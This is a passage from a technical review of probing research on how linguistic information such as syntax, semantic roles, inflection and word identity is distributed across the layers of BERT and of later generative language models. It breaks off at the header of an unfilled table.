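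Part of what syntax probes recover from normal text depends on meaning, so the 2019 scores for whole trees probably overstate how much syntax BERT represents independently of meaning. It is unclear by how much, because unfamiliar input could account for some of the drop in scores on nonsense sentences. The probes were not trained on invented words, and a tokenizer may split such words into unusual pieces. The researchers draw no conclusion about what BERT knows. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

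Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, kept real words and varied the sentence structure instead. They trained structural probes on ordinary English text, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of the decoders Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also used a polar probe, which additionally predicts the direction and type of each link. For the controlled test, they used 80,000 generated sentences in which they could change one property at a time, and mainly checked whether the probe linked the subject to its verb.

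The distance between subject and verb had a large effect on accuracy. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the two without making the structure much more complicated. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary text, accuracy also fell for links deep in the syntax tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probe did about as well as the model's raw vectors with no probe. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that these probes don't simply rely on word statistics.

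The probes also made errors when another noun came between subject and verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", they often linked the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse". They made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number, and when the verb had the wrong form. People also make more agreement errors with an intervening noun, but Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance superficial because the probes fail on short sentences that people find easy.

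These results change how to read an overall score for syntax trees. Most links in English are short, and linking neighbouring words recovered nearly half of all links in Hewitt and Manning's test. A probe can therefore score around 80% while missing many of the long links that distinguish syntax from word order. A replication would reveal this by reporting accuracy separately for each link length.

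The cause of the failures on long links is unclear. The models may represent these links poorly, or in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Diego-Simón and colleagues also point out that most links in the probe's training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may be biased toward short links. Researchers could test this last explanation by training the same probe on text with many more long links.

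## Repeating the layer studies with other languages, label schemes and encoders

Every reference finding about BERT's layers also depends on a language, a label scheme and a training objective, which controls on the probe do not vary. Three groups varied them in 2020 and 2021. De Vries and colleagues applied edge probing to Dutch. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed the same sentences with labels from three theories of semantic roles. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with two encoders trained on different objectives. They also found a fault in mixing weights, the measure the other two groups had relied on.

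### From English to Dutch

De Vries and colleagues probed BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers. They probed for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. For the first two, they used Wikipedia articles and news with equivalent annotations.

The mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and fell towards the top. The tasks followed roughly the same order as in English, with parts of speech early and coreference late. The curves for Wikipedia and news text were mostly the same, so the choice of text seems to matter little as long as the annotation rules stay fixed.

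The study confirms the English sequence only coarsely. It had no tasks for constituents or semantic roles, so it left two of the five steps untested, and the researchers compared the curves without a statistical test. The place of named entities is again uncertain, because their probes all scored between 97.9% and 99.1%.

On every dataset, the probes' weights peaked at a lower layer in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. The researchers suggest that a model with so many languages and such a large vocabulary may have to start turning its general representations back into specific word pieces earlier. BERTje's probes also put more weight on layer 0, except for coreference, perhaps because a word piece is less ambiguous when only one language uses it.

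The layers that worked best also differed between parts of speech. Among the test tokens that at least one probe got wrong, scores for function words such as pronouns rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Nouns became identifiable in early layers and verbs in later ones, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards the top. Results could be uneven even for a single word. BERTje's probes tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly in the lowest layers, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and then correctly again. A peak for "parts of speech" is therefore an average over word classes with different curves, and a test set with more adjectives could move it.

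### The same sentences under three theories of meaning

Linguists disagree about which semantic roles exist. The three schemes that Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared give different labels to the sentence "Mary bought a car":

| Scheme | Mary | A car | What the roles depend on | Labels in the English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | Arg1 | Little; all verbs share the same numbered roles | 5 |
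| VerbNet | Agent | Theme | The verb's class, such as verbs of getting | 23 |
| FrameNet | Buyer | Goods | The type of situation, here a purchase | 189 |

The study used multilingual BERT and English sentences that carry all three kinds of label, so the model and text were the same for every scheme. A linear probe received the vectors of the verb and the participant. Each of these two words had its own mixing weights, which showed which layers the probe relied on for information about it. The study repeated the experiment on a smaller German collection.

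| What the probe reads | Centre of gravity, English | Centre of gravity, German |
|---|---|---|
| A word's dictionary form and class | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency relation, from the head word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| PropBank role, from the verb | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet role, from the verb | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet role, from the verb | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank role, from the participant | 6.11 | 6.12 |
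| VerbNet role, from the participant | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet role, from the participant | 6.16 | 5.75 |

In English, the label scheme hardly affects where the probe reads the participant, but it shifts where the probe reads the verb by more than a layer. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that a probe can't choose between "Buyer" and "Speaker" without knowing what kind of verb it has, and a word's identity is easiest to read from the lower layers. PropBank's numbered roles depend less on the verb and more on syntax, so the PropBank probe uses about the same layers as the dependency probe.

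The position of semantic roles relative to dependencies therefore depends on the label scheme and on whether the researcher looks at the verb or the participant, so "semantics" can't serve as a single reference point. With the same English sentences and the same model, roles come just after dependencies for the verb under PropBank, a full layer before them for the verb under VerbNet, and clearly after them for the participant under any scheme. The published order of BERT's layers is based on PropBank, the scheme closest to syntax. If FrameNet roles appear lower in a new model than expected from that order, the difference may be due entirely to the scheme.

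Even the name of the scheme doesn't specify the labels precisely enough. Other researchers created the German PropBank labels by semi-automatically converting FrameNet labels, and the results still reflect FrameNet's groups of verbs. For example, what people welcome, criticise or regret is labelled Arg3, but what they defend is labelled Arg1. The German PropBank probe therefore treats verbs much as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes do. Its centre of gravity for the verb is 0.83 layers below that of dependencies, compared with 0.11 layers above in English.

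The size of the collection also affects these numbers. In follow-up experiments for *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, Kuznetsov (2021) trained the English probes on between 100 and 5,000 sentences. Less data gave flatter mixing weights, although the rough pattern was visible with 500 to 1,000 sentences. Flatter weights pull a centre of gravity towards the middle of the network, which may explain part of the apparent shift to deeper layers in German. This effect doesn't explain the result for the PropBank verb, which moved the other way.

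Tenney, Das and Pavlick found nearly even weights for relation classification and took this to mean that the information is spread over BERT's layers. Kuznetsov points out that a probe may also produce even weights because it was trained on too few examples to identify the best layers. The relation dataset has about 6,900 training examples by Fayyaz and colleagues' count, and the semantic role dataset has about 599,000.

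Semantic proto-roles, the other task with nearly even layer weights in the original study, also gave different results when Kuznetsov and Gurevych predicted each of 11 properties separately instead of all together. Their probes explained 83% of the variation in whether a participant is sentient but only 11% for whether it is destroyed. On the participant's side, the weights for several properties typical of agents were clearly concentrated on particular layers, in a pattern similar to that for dependencies. Pooling the properties may have hidden this in the original study.

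The format of a task can also change which layers its probe relies on. The probe for inference, which takes a pair of sentences, used relatively high layers of multilingual BERT. Kuznetsov found that a probe for which of two sentences was longer also relied on layers 8 to 10. At least part of inference's high position therefore comes from feeding the model two sentences at once, which weakens it as evidence that sentence meaning comes last.

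### Other training objectives

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which all have 12 layers that each represent a token with 768 numbers. BERT is trained to fill in masked words. XLNet predicts words one at a time in shuffled order, so it learns to use context from both sides. ELECTRA is given sentences in which a small helper model has replaced some words, and it classifies each token as original or replaced.

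The researchers measured compression (higher means easier to extract) separately for each layer. Each centre of gravity below is the average layer number across all 13 layers, weighted by each layer's published compression.

| Task | BERT: best compression | XLNet: best compression | ELECTRA: best compression | Centres of gravity (BERT / XLNet / ELECTRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 (layer 8) | 14.13 (layer 6) | 16.15 (layer 8) | 6.5 / 6.1 / 6.7 |
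| Named entities | 16.87 (layer 9) | 15.46 (layer 4) | 16.88 (layer 6) | 6.5 / 6.0 / 6.4 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (layer 7) | 13.32 (layer 4) | 14.44 (layer 7) | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.4 |
| Coreference | 4.58 (layer 9) | 3.97 (layer 9) | 5.88 (layer 10) | 6.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Relations | 3.04 (layer 9) | 2.97 (layer 10) | 3.37 (layer 8) | 6.6 / 6.4 / 6.7 |

They conclude that XLNet's linguistic information is concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's, and ELECTRA's in deeper ones. The numbers support the claim about XLNet on all five tasks, but the shift in ELECTRA is clear only for dependencies and coreference. ELECTRA's centre of gravity is almost the same as BERT's for semantic roles and relations, and lower than BERT's for named entities.

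The differences look small partly because of the measure. Layer 0 alone reaches roughly a third to two thirds of the best compression, so every layer gets a substantial weight and all the centres are fairly close to 6. The best layers differ more, but some are only slightly better than other layers. For example, XLNet's compression for coreference stays between 3.92 and 3.97 from layer 5 to layer 9.

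*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* independently supports the result on XLNet. The study trained a single linear probe on the concatenated outputs of all the layers. In XLNet, the first layer above the word vectors contained the largest share of the important neurons for semantic tagging, and the paper reports a similar trend on its other tasks.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes these differences. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict specific words at the top of the network, so their last layers may lose linguistic information that isn't needed for that prediction. ELECTRA is trained to detect whether a word fits its context, and that information is still useful for this task.

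The explanation fits dependencies well. Compression falls by 16% in ELECTRA, 27% in BERT and 49% in XLNet between each model's best layer and its last. But on named entities, coreference and relations, ELECTRA loses more than BERT. The explanation also doesn't account for the large difference between XLNet and BERT, since both predict words. XLNet has a modified architecture as well as a different objective, so comparing it with BERT can't isolate the effect of the objective.

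Fine-tuning widened the gap between the models. Merchant and colleagues had found that BERT keeps most of its syntactic information after fine-tuning on an inference task. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the same kind of task. In the last layer, compression for dependencies fell from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT, but from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet. The BERT result is therefore a poor guide to the top layers of other encoders.

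The comparison also matters for anyone who uses published scores as baselines, because which encoder does better depends on the measure. With mixing weights over all layers, XLNet's probes scored slightly higher than BERT's on coreference (91.3 against 91.2 F1) and relations (82.1 against 80.6). But BERT had better compression on both tasks.

### Why mixing weights can mislead

Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately because mixing weights depend on the length, or norm, of the vectors. A layer's contribution to the average has the length

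$$s^{(\ell)}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's weight and $\lVert \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \rVert$ is the length of its vector.

Suppose a probe draws equally on layer 0, with vectors of length 1, and layer 12, with vectors of length 10, and ignores the rest. The two weights must satisfy

$$s^{(0)} \cdot 1 = s^{(12)} \cdot 10, \qquad s^{(0)} + s^{(12)} = 1$$

so they are about 0.91 and 0.09. The centre of gravity is 12 × 0.09, or about 1.1. With vectors of equal length it would be 6. The probe uses both layers equally, but the usual reading of the weights would place the task at the bottom of the network.

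One layer with unusually long or short vectors can distort the centre of gravity. If a probe draws equally on all 13 layers, but the vectors have length 1 in layer 0 and length 10 in the others, layer 0 gets a weight of 0.45 and the centre of gravity falls from 6 to about 3.5.

XLNet comes close to this second case. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the vectors of 500 tokens and found that XLNet's were far shorter at layer 0 than at its other layers, while BERT's were about the same length at every layer. They therefore reject a conclusion from *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020), whose mixing weights suggested that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference.

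A result in that earlier study supports their objection. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average of all layers lowered the score of the large version of XLNet by only 0.1 points. If its layer-0 vectors are as short as those of the base version, they would contribute almost nothing to that average, so the probe can't have depended on them much.

Researchers can fix this by scaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them, which Fayyaz and colleagues also tried, or by training a separate probe on each layer. A separate probe can adjust its weights to the scale of its layer, but it misses information that only a combination of layers provides. Scaling keeps the combination and takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to omit it from a replication that uses mixing weights.

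The problem is probably mild for the original work on BERT, because BERT's vectors vary little in length, although Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might matter. It can't explain why probes for VerbNet and PropBank labels rely on different layers for the verb, because both sets of probes use the same vectors.

Vector lengths are more likely to distort the comparison of BERTje with multilingual BERT, since they may follow a different pattern across the layers of each model. De Vries and colleagues also trained single-layer probes for parts of speech, which largely avoid this problem. These probes showed very little difference between the models for function words, and layer 6 was at or near the peak in both models for nouns, verbs and other open classes. The claim that multilingual BERT's best layers come earlier should be checked with scaled vectors before anyone uses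 it as a reference finding.

### What held across the encoders

The general shape of the layer curve is the most consistent result. In all 15 combinations of model and task that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, compression is lowest at layer 0, peaks between layers 4 and 10, and is lower again at layer 12. The mixing weights for Dutch also fall towards the top layers. A curve that rose all the way to the last layer in a new encoder of this size would be a departure from earlier results or a sign of a bug.

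The order of tasks replicated less well. In the compression figures for all three models, semantic roles peak one or two layers before dependencies and have a lower centre of gravity. This reverses the published order, even for BERT. The reversal is slight in BERT, where compression for semantic roles is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8, but BERT still lacks the expected gap in the other direction. Coreference does come after both tasks in every model. A cautious hypothesis for another encoder would therefore place coreference after the other two tasks and leave their order open.

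These studies covered a narrow range of languages and models. Dutch, English and German are closely related, and de Vries and colleagues leave open whether the results extend beyond Indo-European languages. All the text models in the three studies were small, with 12 layers, and all could use the words on both sides of a token. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) later followed nine levels of linguistic structure through the layers and training of speech models, and found that syntax consistently emerged last in training.

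## Repeating the layer studies on large generative models

XLNet and ELECTRA resemble BERT more closely than current generative models do. GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek differ from BERT in the direction of attention, the size of the network, the tokeniser and the training text all at once. If their layer curves also differ from BERT's, any of these changes could be the reason, and researchers need to rule them out before concluding that the model organises language differently.

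### Words that come too late

"Watch" is a noun in "Watch sales fell" and a verb in "Watch the play", but only the words after it show which. A decoder can't use later words, so it gives "Watch" the same hidden state in both sentences at every layer, whereas BERT can give it different ones. A probe on the decoder must therefore give "Watch" the same label in both sentences and get one wrong.

Many ambiguous words don't cause this problem. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, mention the sentence "We watch the play", in which "watch" and "play" could each be a noun or a verb. A decoder can use the clues here because they come before the ambiguous words ("We" before "watch", "the" before "play").

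The handicap therefore varies by task. A part-of-speech probe uses one word's vector, which has no information about the words to its right, while a probe for dependencies or coreference uses two vectors, the later of which can reflect the earlier word. The change to a decoder may thus most affect part of speech, supposedly the first step in BERT's order. Context then adds less to the part-of-speech score, which makes the task's expected layer less reliable.

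Liu and colleagues worked around this problem by giving each decoder the same paragraph twice and measuring only the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the whole of the first. They had also tried using only the earlier tokens, but this left tokens near the start of a paragraph with too few others to compare with. Repetition restores the missing context, but unlike BERT, the decoder has to find the matching place in the first copy. If that takes a few layers, a property could appear in a later layer than it would in an encoder with the same abilities.

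Another solution is to probe whole sentences through their last tokens, which have nearly the whole sentence to their left. This works for properties of sentences, but it can't replace a test that labels individual words.

### Word pieces, wide vectors and extreme values

Which piece of a word a probe reads matters more in a decoder than in an encoder. If a tokeniser splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the decoder's vector for "walk" cannot reflect the ending, so a probe on the first piece has no direct evidence of the past tense. In BERT, the vector for either piece can carry that evidence. Li and Subramani use the last piece and acknowledge that this may not suit every architecture. They also found that BERT and DeBERTa (a later encoder) tend to split words into more pieces than GPT-2 and Qwen2 do, so the last piece can be a different part of the same word in different models.

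Averaging the pieces has a drawback too. Li and Subramani tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" by adding and subtracting the models' starting vectors. The expected word ranked markedly higher when each word had a single vector than when they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

Large models also have wider vectors, which give a linear probe more weights. The part-of-speech probe with 13,056 weights on BERT-base would have 69,632 on Llama-3-8B, whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this makes memorising easier. For inflection at layer 0, the score on random labels (their accuracy minus their selectivity) is 0.59 in BERT-base and 0.87 in Llama-3-8B, although the probes are about equally accurate on the real labels.

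Tokenisation could explain part of the difference, because many words share a last piece such as "ed", so it doesn't identify the word. But GPT-2 Small also scores 0.59, even though its tokeniser splits fewer words than BERT's. Its vectors are as wide as BERT-base's, so width looks like the more important factor. BERT-base and Llama are closer by the middle layer, at 0.42 and 0.49, so wide vectors inflate scores most at the bottom of the network, where many studies take their baseline.

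Some decoders also produce a few very large activations. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B is around 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B rise gradually to between 30 and 40 in the last layers. A single very large activation can dominate a vector's length, its distance to other vectors and any average over layers. XLNet's uneven vector lengths caused the same problem for mixing weights. A linear probe can learn a small weight for such an activation, but clustering and similarity measures cannot. Anyone comparing layers across these models needs to report whether and how they rescaled the vectors.

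### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani have made the broadest comparison of old and new models. They studied 25 models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, including BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama. The study covers English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they trained one probe to predict a word's inflection and another to predict its lexeme, the dictionary word it is a form of.

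They repeated both studies using a linear probe and a small network with 64 hidden units, and ran control tasks throughout. The linear probe is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights and has an exact solution. It therefore needs no random seed, which removes one source of variation between replications.

These are the linear results for English at the bottom, middle and top of four models:

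| Model | Numbers per vector | Inflection: accuracy | Inflection: selectivity | Lexeme: accuracy | Lexeme: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.93 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.93 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.09 / 0.17 / 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.13 / 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.04 / 0.14 / 0.13 |
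| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 0.91 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.04 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.15 / 0.12 |

Probes can recover inflection from every layer of both encoders and decoders. Li and Subramani report a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, highest in Russian and German, and conclude that the models learn general rules of inflection instead of memorising each form. The table supports this conclusion from the middle layers upwards. At layer 0 of Llama, however, a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, so its score of 0.91 there is not evidence that the model has learned a rule.

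The flat curve is a robust finding but a weak test of BERT's layer order. English words mostly show their inflection in their spelling, so the label is already about 93% readable from BERT's starting vectors, and context can add only a few points. Because the label remains readable throughout the layers, it can't be tied to any particular one.

The lexeme results look more like the earlier finding that BERT's lower layers hold information about words. Accuracy starts high and declines, but much less in the newer models. It drops by 0.35 between the bottom and top layers of BERT-base, but by only 0.12 in Llama-3-8B. In several recent decoders, accuracy dips and then recovers. In Gemma-2-2B, it falls to 0.69 halfway through the layers and is back at 0.79 three-quarters of the way through.

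The selectivity of the lexeme probes at the top layer is almost the same in BERT and Llama (0.10 and 0.12), so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that newer models keep more information about individual words. Most of that difference could come from wider vectors, which also make random labels easier to learn.

Selectivity is lower at layer 0 than in the middle layers in all four models, which also undermines the claim that lexical information comes first. Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as near zero and infer that the probes retrieve words by memorising them. The English values reach about 0.18 in some models, but they are far below those for inflection.

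The task itself makes low values likely, so they don't show that models lack lexical knowledge. Once a probe can identify the form "walked", the label "walk" is nearly as arbitrary as a random one, except that "walks" and "walking" share it. A control task that assigns random labels to word forms is thus almost the same task. The low values do show that high accuracy in the bottom layers mostly reflects which word went in, as one would expect of vectors that have hardly changed since the input.

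The probe with hidden units seldom helped. In English it was usually no more selective than the linear probe, and where it was more accurate on lexemes, the gain often came from memorisation. Turkish was the main exception. In several models there, only the probe with hidden units could extract lexical information selectively. Turkish packs many grammatical endings into one word, so a replication in such a language should not rely on linear probes alone.

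### Compression, steering and training

In the middle layers of some decoders, nearly all the variation between vectors lies along a single direction. Li and Subramani measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They counted how many of these directions are needed to account for half of the variance.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
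|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 123 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 184 | 1 | 9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 404 | 310 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 373 | 240 | 35 |

The inflection probe scores 0.97 at the middle of Pythia-6.9B, where one direction covers 90% of the variance, so the "compression" in these layers does not seem to have discarded inflection. A simpler reading is that a few extreme activations account for most of the variance, which keeps the count of directions low, while the grammatical information sits in the small remainder. Li and Subramani themselves trace the low counts to such outliers. Their text groups OLMo-2 with the compressed models, but its 310 directions in their table clearly place it with Llama.

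This matters for replications that measure variance or similarity, because a method that keeps only the main directions would discard nearly everything a probe can read from Pythia's middle layers. The results would wrongly suggest that grammatical information is abruptly lost.

Li and Subramani also tested whether they could change a word's vector from one inflection to another. They calculated the average vector for each category, subtracted a multiple of the average for the other categories, and added the result to the vectors of 1,000 test words. In most models this raised the probe's probability for the new category by 0.9 to 1.0. In the Qwen2.5 models, the increase fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 about a tenth of the way up the layers, which they attribute to compression.

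Their appendix complicates that explanation by singling out DeBERTa, which drops sharply at about three-quarters depth without any comparable compression in its middle layers. The test also shows only that adding a vector changes the classifier's answer. Li and Subramani say they did not check whether the model would write a different word.

The two properties differ most clearly across snapshots from training. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, probes could read inflection with high accuracy from early in training onward, while lexeme accuracy peaked early and then declined. In OLMo-2, selectivity rose with training even as lexeme accuracy fell. A probe on the finished model can therefore be better evidence of linguistic structure than a more accurate probe on an early snapshot.

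### Two versions of one paper

Citations of Li and Subramani on BERT's layer order need to specify the version. The October 2025 abstract reported results on eight English tasks and an order from syntax to discourse that persisted in newer models. The July 2026 ACL conference version covers two properties, lexical identity and inflection, in six languages.

The published abstract does not report an eight-task result. The published version cannot be cited for the claim that BERT's order holds in 25 models, because neither of the two properties it covers tests the steps from syntax to semantic roles and coreference. The difference in scope does not show that the earlier result was wrong or that anyone withdrew it.

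### From small phrases to whole clauses

*Derivational Probing* examined the order in which parts of a syntax tree emerge across a model's layers. In BERT, links inside small phrases had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its dependents. In the same experiment on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, reported in the appendix, the two sets of links had nearly the same expected layers. *Derivational Probing* calls this a parallel build-up, in contrast to BERT's bottom-up one.

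Among the studies here, this is the most direct test of whether a BERT layer order holds in decoders, because the sentences, labels, probe and measure all stayed the same. The order did not hold. This does not yet show that GPT-2 builds its trees differently, because its vectors cannot reflect later words. In "The concert caused a major stir", the vector for "concert" cannot reflect "caused", and the vector for "major" cannot reflect "stir". The structural probe compares the two vectors in a pair, so it has to infer each link using one vector that was computed without the other word. The missing context affects both kinds of link and could reduce a difference between them.

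The researchers concentrated on BERT because their method follows a complete sentence up through the layers, whereas GPT-2 also adds structure from one word to the next. A fairer replication might give GPT-2 each sentence twice, or remove the restriction that stops it attending to later words and retrain it before probing. Either would help separate the effect of attention direction from the effects of other differences between the models.

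*Derivational Probing* also tested whether the layer at which BERT connects subject and verb affects its grammatical judgments, using pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The clause-level links tended to form early in BERT-base's failures and late in BERT-large's, and the paper infers that the best point for them to form is somewhere in between.

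That inference rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions. The error bars come from five probe seeds and don't account for the small number of sentences. The idea is worth testing on harder sentences, but the evidence is too weak to set expectations for a new model.

### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

The largest model in this group is DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared how the model represents sentences that share a structure with how it represents sentences that share a meaning. They mostly didn't use trained probes, which avoids the problem that wider vectors give a probe more weights.

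For syntax, they used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired each original sentence with an English paraphrase. They represented each sentence by the vectors of its last six tokens for syntax and its last three for meaning, either joined end to end or averaged.

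The similarity measure asks whether two sets of sentences have the same neighbours. Take an original sentence and its nearest neighbour among the other originals. If the model represents what the pairs share, the partners of these two sentences should also be close to each other. To measure this, the researchers rank the sentences in each set by their distance from a given sentence. If $\bar{r}_{A\to B}$ is the average rank in set $B$ of sentences that are nearest neighbours in set $A$, $\bar{r}_{B\to A}$ is the same with the sets swapped, and $N$ is the number of pairs, then

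$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{\bar{r}_{A\to B} + \bar{r}_{B\to A}}{N}$$

If the two sets are unrelated, both averages are about $N/2$ and the similarity is about 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, both averages are 1 and the similarity is $1 - 2/N$, or 0.999 for 2,000 pairs. The measure uses only ranks, so rotating or rescaling a whole layer does not change it.

With the tokens joined, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and did not fall clearly until the last layer. Smaller models gave qualitatively similar results, although in Gemma3-12b paraphrase similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

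Acevedo and colleagues say this partially confirms the pipeline. It supports the idea that syntactic information becomes available before sentence meaning does, but not the familiar three-part summary, since syntax has no peak in the middle layers and meaning peaks there instead of in the top layers.

Even the supporting evidence needs care, because the syntax test is a test of part-of-speech sequences. A probe on BERT's starting vectors, which carry no context, scored 88 on parts of speech. Similarity could be high in DeepSeek's first layers for the same reason, if words like "the" and "a", or "at" and "behind", start with similar vectors. Running the measure on an untrained copy and on the starting vectors alone would show how much of the early syntax the network computes. Paraphrases differ in words and word order by design, which lowers their similarity in the early layers regardless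 of the order of processing.

Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove one kind of information and leave the other. They averaged the vectors of all the other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, so that meanings cancel out and structure remains. The average of a sentence's translations into six languages served the same purpose for meaning. To remove either from a sentence vector $\mathbf{X}$, they subtracted the part that points along the average $\mathbf{S}$:

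$$\mathbf{X} \;\to\; \mathbf{X} - \frac{\mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{S}}{|\mathbf{S}|^2}\,\mathbf{S}$$

Removing meaning left syntactic similarity largely intact, but removing syntax lowered the similarity of paraphrases, most in the central layers. The researchers took this as a sign that syntax is more independent than meaning, which agrees with linguists who treat syntax as a separate module.

Two simple tests on the same vectors gave a different picture. One was a linear probe for the part-of-speech sequence, the other a search for the correct paraphrase among each sentence's three nearest candidates. Each score is from the best layer:

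| What they removed | Part-of-speech sequence correct | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| An unrelated syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here, removing syntax makes paraphrases slightly easier to find. The two kinds of information look separable both ways, and the asymmetry disappears, so it may have come more from the neighbour measure than from DeepSeek. In both results, subtracting one direction removes much of one kind of information without destroying the other.

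The experiment has other limitations. No sentence was longer than ten words, and such short sentences rarely contain long-distance relations, which separate syntax from word order most clearly. The two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the central vectors.

### Is the middle special?

The results for Hewitt and Manning's trees in BERT and for the paraphrases in DeepSeek are both best near the middle of the network. This may be due as much to middle layers in general as to syntax or meaning. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a single vector to represent a whole text. Intermediate layers consistently gave better results than the last layer, both in Transformers and in state-space models, which carry a running summary forward instead of using attention.

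Skean and colleagues also developed measures of a layer's quality based on how much it compresses its input, the geometry of its vectors and how little they change when the input changes slightly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which relates the layers of language models to brain activity, reports that these measures correlate strongly with performance and peak at the same intermediate layers. It takes this as both empirical and theoretical support for a general advantage of intermediate layers.

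The result extends Peters and colleagues' observation that systems learned to put most weight on layers below the top. It supports the weak expectation that a decoder's last layer won't be the best one for reading out linguistic information. It neither supports nor contradicts the order of tasks in BERT, because the 32 tasks aren't steps in a linguistic analysis.

If nearly every property is easiest to read from the middle layers, a peak there for dependency trees is not evidence that those layers specialise in syntax. To show that they do, a study would have to find that syntax peaks in different layers from topic, sentiment or sentence similarity, using the same model and the same kind of probe.

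### Function words and vector length

Liu and colleagues claim to have found the layered structure reported for BERT without using probes, in five models: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. Penn, one of the three researchers, had co-written the 2022 re-analysis that called the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

Their measure combines the direction and length of vectors. They calculate the cosine similarity between a token's vector and every other vector in the text, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They then fit a straight line to predict each vector's length from this similarity. The token is a "magnet" if the line fits well. It attracts if vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be longer, and repels if they tend to be shorter. The strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the line explains, with a minus sign for repelling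 tokens.

In 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each, the repelling tokens in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "of". Magnet strength correlated with whether a word was a function word or a content word; this correlation reached about 0.8 and declined with depth. In all five models, many tokens then changed polarity, though at different depths and in different ways.

The correlation shows that word type shapes the geometry of early layers in decoders as well as in BERT. Liu and colleagues connect the early pattern with syntax and the later one with meaning, but the early pattern is closer to the claim about surface information than to the one about syntax. A network can tell function words from content words without analysing the sentence, because "the" is a function word wherever it occurs. Function words are also by far the most frequent words, so frequency alone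 might give their vectors an unusual position.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment on BERT alone. The researchers fine-tuned it separately for part-of-speech tagging and for sentiment classification. Then they zeroed the vectors of strong magnets, choosing repelling ones in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers. They compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random tokens.

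| Layer | Tagging: magnets removed | Tagging: random tokens removed | Sentiment: magnets removed | Sentiment: random tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
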